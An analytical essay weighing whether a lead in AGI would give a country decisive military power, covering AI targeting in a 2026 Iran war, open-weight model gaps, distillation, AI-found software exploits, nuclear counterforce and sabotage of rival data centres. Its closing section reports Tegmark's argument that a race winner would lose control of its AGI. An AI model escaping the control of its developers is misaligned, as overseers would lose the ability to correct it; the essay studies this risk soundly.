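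The Pentagon's Replicator programme is an example of the delays. It began in 2023 with a promise to field thousands of expendable autonomous systems within 18 to 24 months, but by August 2025 it had delivered only hundreds. Most were Switchblades, which cost about $100,000 each and had performed poorly in Ukraine, where most expendable drones cost less than $1,000. Officials who worked on the programme blamed bureaucracy more than technology. They said that a committee of the military services chose the aircraft, and that separate offices managed the purchase of the Switchblade aircraft and its munition. The effort took about as long as the lead that Aschenbrenner thinks would bring complete dominance.

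Military culture can waste even more time. From 2014 the US Army paired Apache helicopters with Shadow drones, which were meant to extend what the pilots could see. The Shadow was already becoming obsolete, and some units left theirs behind when they went to war. Steckler, whose squadron won an award partly for its commitment to the project, says the Army kept it going until 2025 because officers had more to gain from reporting success than from admitting failure. An AI adviser could have pointed out the problem, but the company commanders who had stopped using the drones could have done so too.

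War can remove many of these obstacles. In the summer of 2025 SpektreWorks, a company with perhaps fifteen employees, won a $30 million contract for a cheap attack drone called LUCAS, which was used in combat less than a year later. Steckler thinks a total war with China would remove most of the barriers, though not the shortage of factories and parts. Once that war began, it might be too late to redesign forces and train people to use the new weapons. China's army has its own problems, including a lack of recent combat experience, and one can't tell from Steckler's study of the American military which country would adapt faster.

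Most arguments for a decisive advantage also assume that a country's government can use what its companies invent. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in 2026 casts some doubt on that assumption. The military had already built Anthropic's model, Claude, into Maven, its main AI system for finding targets. Anthropic wanted guarantees that the government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon refused and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

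The government fell out with Anthropic, one of the country's leading AI companies, while using its model. The damage was limited because OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed Pentagon contracts without the guarantees Anthropic had demanded, though Steckler notes that both then faced criticism and resignations. Aschenbrenner expects the government to take charge of AGI development before superintelligence arrives, which would make it less dependent on the companies' consent. It would still need the cooperation of researchers, some of whom have shown they are willing to leave.

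### The 2026 war with Iran

The American and Israeli bombing campaign against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, tested what AI could add to an already powerful air force. According to an official whom Steckler cites, older image-recognition software had raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude raised it to 5,000. In the first 38 days, American forces struck more than 13,000 targets, or about 340 a day. With Maven, the military could apparently process targets many times faster than it could strike them, so faster AI would probably have added little.

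Arquilla (2026), in *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*, argues that AI-aided bombing failed in Iran, as earlier bombing campaigns had elsewhere. On the first day, a strike on an elementary school killed 150 people, 120 of them children. Arquilla, a long-time defence analyst, says that the AI relied on data from before the school opened a decade ago, and that the people who approved the strike did not check recent satellite images. During the most intense weeks, they had on average less than three minutes for each target. A more intelligent system would have helped only if it had detected that its data was old and searched for newer data.

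Iran had far weaker AI and a far weaker air force than the United States, but it could build cheap drones in large numbers. Urbanski writes that drones costing a few thousand dollars each forced the United States to fire interceptors costing millions, and that it used up about half its Patriot missiles, which will take four to five years to replace. In *Losing the War of the Future* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2026), Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger who studies military AI at CNAS, argues that drones and AI are making the United States and its adversaries more evenly matched, and that America will not have the lead in them that it once had in stealth and guided weapons. This is more convincing for drones than for AI, since American companies still make the most capable models. But the war suggests that having those models is not enough to protect an army from cheap weapons.

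The war has two weaknesses as evidence against Aschenbrenner and Amodei. First, air campaigns have often failed to make governments give in, with or without AI, so the disappointing result may reflect the limits of bombing more than those of AI. Second, the military used AI mainly to select targets faster, whereas Aschenbrenner and Amodei expect AGI to invent new weapons and build them in enormous numbers. No model did that in 2026. LUCAS, the cheap drone that the United States brought into service quickly, was a copy of Iran's Shahed.

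## Whether a lead would last and could be used against a nuclear power

Better AI would decide a war only if the rival had nothing close to it, and in 2026 China was not far behind. Most of the best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are Chinese, while the leading American companies keep their best models closed, on their own computers. Epoch AI finds that the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. The gap in ability is about the same as the one between OpenAI's GPT-5 and its later GPT-5.5.

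Britain's AI Security Institute estimates in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that leading open-weight models trail the frontier in hacking by four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The newer estimate is based on two Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro.

These figures cover only models that outsiders can test. The leading American companies have stronger unreleased models, and Chinese companies have private models too. In The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, Carlos Perez of the security firm TrustedSec says the real gap could be larger or smaller than public comparisons suggest.

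Benchmarks can also make a follower look closer to the leader than it is. *How far behind are open models?*, an earlier comparison across 17 benchmarks, found open models four to six months behind on tests with public questions but eight to ten months behind on tests with secret ones. Some developers may have trained their models on the public questions, deliberately or not. The estimates also don't measure how many copies of a model a country can run. A country with few advanced chips could have a model as good as the leader's and still run far fewer copies of it.

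### Copying the leader

One way to catch up is distillation, which means training a model on another model's outputs. The follower asks the stronger model many questions, discards the bad answers, and trains its own model to imitate the good ones. This lets the follower skip much of the trial and error that the leader went through.

The Chinese company DeepSeek showed how well this works in January 2025. It collected about 800,000 examples, most of them written by a version of its reasoning model R1, and used them to train smaller models that Alibaba and Meta had released. One of these did much better at mathematics than a model of the same size that had learned to reason by trial and error.

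Distillation works only while a rival can query the leader's model. A company that sells its model to millions of customers can block suspicious accounts and hide the model's reasoning, but it still has to show them the answers. A government that had superintelligence could keep it secret, and a rival would then have to steal it or develop its own.

Aschenbrenner argues in *Situational Awareness* that theft would be enough to end an American lead. He thinks someone could explain the most important algorithms in a one-hour call, and that Chinese engineers already know how to run large training projects. If China stole a finished automated AI researcher, it could start its own intelligence explosion and might even finish first by taking less care. His case for a decisive American lead therefore depends on much better security than he saw in 2024.

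### Whether a few months could be enough

A lead of four to seven months is much shorter than the one- to three-year lead that Aschenbrenner compares with the Gulf War. It is also shorter than armed forces usually take to adopt a new weapon, so The Cipher Brief calls such a lead militarily meaningless.

Aschenbrenner replies that an intelligence explosion would produce far more progress in each month. If AI made research ten times faster, a four-month lead would contain more than three years of progress at the old speed. Measurements of today's gap can't refute this, because people still direct most of the research.

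However, the follower would presumably have its own intelligence explosion four months later. The leader would be far ahead for a while, but would have to use its advantage within those four months or keep extending it. New factories take longer than that to build even in China, so drone swarms and missile shields would probably come too late unless AI also transformed construction. Hacking is the form of attack best suited to a short lead.

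### The cyber route

In 2026 Claude Mythos Preview showed that an AI model could find and exploit serious flaws in widely used software. That June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence alliance of the United States and four other English-speaking countries, warned that AI was making cyberattacks faster, larger and more sophisticated. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, infers from the warning that the agencies no longer believe anyone can restrict such abilities to well-meaning users.

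By October a Chinese open-weight model, GLM 5.3, could also produce working browser attacks. Browser makers often publish the code that repairs a flaw before the update reaches users, and an attacker can study the repair to find the flaw. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, GLM 5.3 used such repairs to build working attacks on six Firefox releases. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 and needed only one click from the victim. A country that relied on its lead in hacking would have had to act quickly.

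RAND's study of four contests in future warfare gives a reason to expect that the advantage in cyberwarfare will eventually pass to defenders. Today an attacker needs to find only one flaw among millions of lines of code, while the defender has to protect them all. But the defender has the code first, so if AI removed most of the flaws before anyone installed the software, even a brilliant attacker would find little to exploit. According to ScienceBlog, the RAND researchers add that an enemy who took over the AI guarding a network would control the network.

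This forecast is about the long run. Armies use old software for decades and can be slow to repair it, so for a time the leader might be able to fix its own systems while attacking a rival whose AI was worse at finding the same flaws. Fearon, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, accepts that such one-sided control could greatly strengthen an army in the short run, though he doesn't know whether it is realistic. If both sides could get into each other's networks, he thinks this might slightly favor peace, since neither could trust its own weapons to work.

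A cyberattack on an army would also have to succeed against many separate systems at about the same time, and the attacker could not rehearse it on the real systems without risking discovery. Mythos and its successors can break into software, but nobody has shown that AI can keep a large country's armed forces shut down long enough to defeat them.

### Finding every nuclear weapon

Against China, a lead would be decisive only if it also dealt with China's nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks it likely that superintelligence could do this before China fired them. Better sensors would find even the quietest submarines and the trucks that carry missiles. Millions or billions of drones the size of mice would slip into the country and sabotage its nuclear forces. Robot factories would build thousands of interceptors for every remaining missile. He also allows for inventions no one can foresee,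 such as a way to deactivate all the weapons remotely.

Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani examined these possibilities in *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* (*Foreign Affairs*, 2025). Winter-Levy studies AI and security at the Carnegie Endowment, and Lalwani worked on technology policy at the White House. They explained to 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with a podcast, why each kind of target would be difficult.

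Submarines hide in tens of millions of square miles of ocean. Radar barely penetrates seawater, sound travels through it in complicated ways, and modern submarines are so quiet that they have sometimes collided with each other. AI could search for them by combining faint clues from sonar, magnetic detectors and satellites that look for wakes on the surface. The defender could respond by playing recordings of submarines through underwater loudspeakers, or by keeping its real submarines close to home. One surviving submarine might be enough for devastating retaliation, since Winter-Levy says a submarine can carry as many as 200 warheads.

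Finding missile trucks is easier for AI because it resembles the image-recognition tasks AI already does well. In most published models, the attacker finds only the rough area where each truck is and bombards it with nuclear warheads, so a smaller search area makes the attack much more practical. The defender could hang netting over roads, build dummy trucks, drive the real ones faster, or shoot down satellites in a crisis. Even a perfect attack would mean using nuclear weapons first, which an American president might refuse to do.

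### Decoys and the limits of computing

RAND's researchers expect AI to help the side that hides as well as the side that searches. They describe "fog of war machines", systems that would direct decoys, send fake radio traffic and move real weapons when no satellite was overhead. An early version of this idea, published in War on the Rocks in 2019, suggested that deception might become AI's most important military use.

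Decoys work partly because it is hard to combine reports from many sensors. If three sensors each detect ten objects, there are about 13 trillion ways to match the reports that might refer to the same object. With twenty objects each, the number has 37 digits. This kind of problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case both exactly and quickly. Edward Geist of RAND, whose work Fearon cites, argues that even superintelligence could not do the matching well enough to guarantee a disarming strike.

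The mathematics alone doesn't support that conclusion. Finding the shortest delivery route is also NP-hard, yet delivery companies find very good routes. A good solution may not be enough for a nuclear attack, though. An attacker with an independent 99 per cent chance of destroying each of 100 weapons would destroy them all only about 37 per cent of the time. An attacker with vast numbers of weapons, which Aschenbrenner expects the leader to have, could avoid some of the work of telling real targets from decoys by striking both, but it would still have to detect every real target.

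### Stopping retaliation

The country with the lead might try to stop the order to fire the weapons instead of destroying them. Winter-Levy considers hacking the most plausible way for AI to do this, and the hardest to assess. The American system for commanding nuclear forces has more than 150 parts, and some countries have command bunkers 700 metres underground. Even cutting communications might not prevent retaliation. British submarines carry a letter from the prime minister that may tell the commander what to do if the country has been destroyed, and the Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter that could launch a response if its leaders were dead.

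Missile defence would have to stop whatever the rival did launch. Aschenbrenner points to Iran's 2024 attack on Israel, when the defenders said they had stopped 99 per cent of about 300 drones and missiles. If all 300 had carried nuclear warheads, three would have got through. An intercontinental missile is also far faster than most of what Iran launched and can release decoys that cost less than the interceptors fired at them. Winter-Levy says a shield against North Korea's small arsenal might cost the United States $3.5 trillion over 20 years. An industrial explosion could make interceptors much cheaper, but missiles and decoys would become cheaper too if the rival had a similar boom.

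A nuclear power could also deliver bombs without missiles. Russia is developing Poseidon, a nuclear-powered torpedo that can cross an ocean. Fearon suggests that a frightened government could hide small bombs in the enemy's country in advance, as smugglers hide drugs. It could also keep its submarines in a large lake, out of reach of anti-submarine forces. He concedes that someone arguing the other side, with enough imagination, can always propose an AI that defeats the latest defence. He argues that the discussion then stops being useful, because any weapon that the laws of physics allow becomes a threat.

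### The steps that neither side has shown

Pimpale (2026) argues in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* that a disarming strike could become possible without unknown inventions, because AI could cut the cost of developing and making military hardware to about a tenth by the mid-2030s. In *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale identifies the necessary technologies as satellites that watch the ground constantly, missile defence in space and better guidance. All of them already exist in some form but are too expensive or slow to deploy on a large enough scale. A country with weaker AI might not be able to build countermeasures fast enough.

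Speed is a weakness in the sceptics' argument. SLDinfo's *AI and International Security* (2026) recounts a scenario in which AI makes research on underwater sensors ten times faster. By 2040, navies would have sensors that nobody had expected before the end of the century, and the last of America's twelve planned Columbia-class submarines would not yet have made its first deployment. In this scenario, the United States would be the one in danger. A temporary advantage in tracking submarines also has a precedent. From the 1960s to the 1980s, the US Navy was often good at tracking Soviet submarines, which were noisy and had to pass through narrow waters to reach the Atlantic. But Winter-Levy says it never came close to finding enough of them for a disarming strike.

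Aschenbrenner has not shown how a government could know that such a strike would work. The government would have one attempt, with no full test beforehand, and would have to trust that its AI had found every submarine and hidden bomb. Lalwani doubts that a president would accept an AI's assurance that it had located all of China's nuclear weapons. Superintelligence might improve simulations of the strike, but it would still depend on information that China was trying to falsify.

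The sceptics have not shown that a rival would have time to respond. Netting and dummy trucks are cheap and quick to deploy, but new submarines and command systems take years. Lalwani acknowledges that a very fast takeoff, meaning a sudden jump in AI capability, could change the assessment. Fearon's confidence is more plausible if the rival starts preparing before the leader has superintelligence, which China has good reason to do.

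A lead that fell short of disarming China could still matter where vital interests were not at stake. Fearon thinks that the first country to exploit AI on the battlefield might be able to seize territory that a nuclear power does not consider vital, or keep an enemy from seizing it. He guesses that once several countries had such AI, it would favour the defender. On vital matters, he thinks the willingness to risk nuclear war would count for more than the size of an army or economy. The United States has thousands more warheads than North Korea but has not been able to make it give up its own.

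### What the rival would do first

The rival could act before the leader finished. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang accept in *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025) that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive advantage, and they infer that other powers would sabotage any attempt to get it alone. Rivals could begin with cyberattacks on the leader's AI projects and go as far as bombing its data centres. The three writers call this standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction, and want governments to use it to discourage a race for dominance.

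This means Aschenbrenner's claim counts against his strategy. The more certain China was that an American lead would be decisive, the more reason it would have to attack while it still had a working nuclear deterrent. Aschenbrenner acknowledges in a footnote that countries would have a big incentive to disable enemy AI centres before anyone pulled irreversibly ahead. He hopes to avoid an attack by offering China a settlement once it knows it can't win, but that is also when China would have the least to lose by attacking.

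Karl Mueller of RAND, another contributor to the collection by Kreps and colleagues, argues that a threat to retaliate in kind might not deter the country that is behind, because it would lose less if each destroyed the other's data centres. But he also allows that China might not attack. Its leaders might let the Americans reach AGI first, steal the results and try to put them to better use. They might also doubt that Washington could control a system built by a private company.

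Sabotage would also require a rival to know how close the leader was. In the same collection, the political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the most dangerous period is the uncertain one before AGI arrives, when governments can easily misjudge each other. *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* rejects threats of preventive war and proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience instead. Aschenbrenner thinks any agreement on restraint would collapse. A few months of secret AI work might change the balance of power, while a little cheating on Cold War arms treaties could not, because those treaties left each side with thousands of warheads.

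In their "AGI Rideout" strategy, Frelinger and Mueller recommend resilience, which does not depend on an agreement. In nuclear planning, riding out an attack means absorbing it and still being able to respond. An AI industry that could do the same would be a less attractive target. This plan would be sound if the leader's advantage were large but temporary, but of little use if a few months' delay really meant permanent defeat.

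In RAND's exercises, belief in a first-mover advantage was associated with a more aggressive response, which suggests how much such beliefs could affect a government's choices. In six sessions of a scenario called Two Moonshots, Predd and colleagues told participants that China had begun a $200 billion programme to reach AGI within 12 months, and then that an American company claimed to have reached it and wanted government help. Participants who worried more about AI's danger to humanity than about falling behind China were willing to give up some of the American advantage for an understanding with China. Participants began considering riskier policies without an actual wonder weapon, though six discussions can't predict what a president would do.

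### Whether the leader would control what it built

Max Tegmark argues in *The AGI Entente Delusion* that companies are closer to building AGI than to knowing how to control it, so the winner of a race would lose control of its AGI. The entente strategy would then give no country a military advantage, even if the rival did nothing.

Aschenbrenner also considers loss of control a serious danger, and sees it as a reason to want a longer lead. A leader two years ahead could slow down for perhaps six months in the middle of the intelligence explosion, or use much of its computing power for safety research. He thinks a leader only two months ahead would have no time to spare and would almost certainly rush. Tegmark could answer that extra time helps only if researchers find a solution before it runs out.

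By the 2026 estimates, the six-month pause in Aschenbrenner's example would use up most or all of the American lead. If the United States spent those months making its AI safe, it would have little or no time left to turn that AI into weapons before China caught up.
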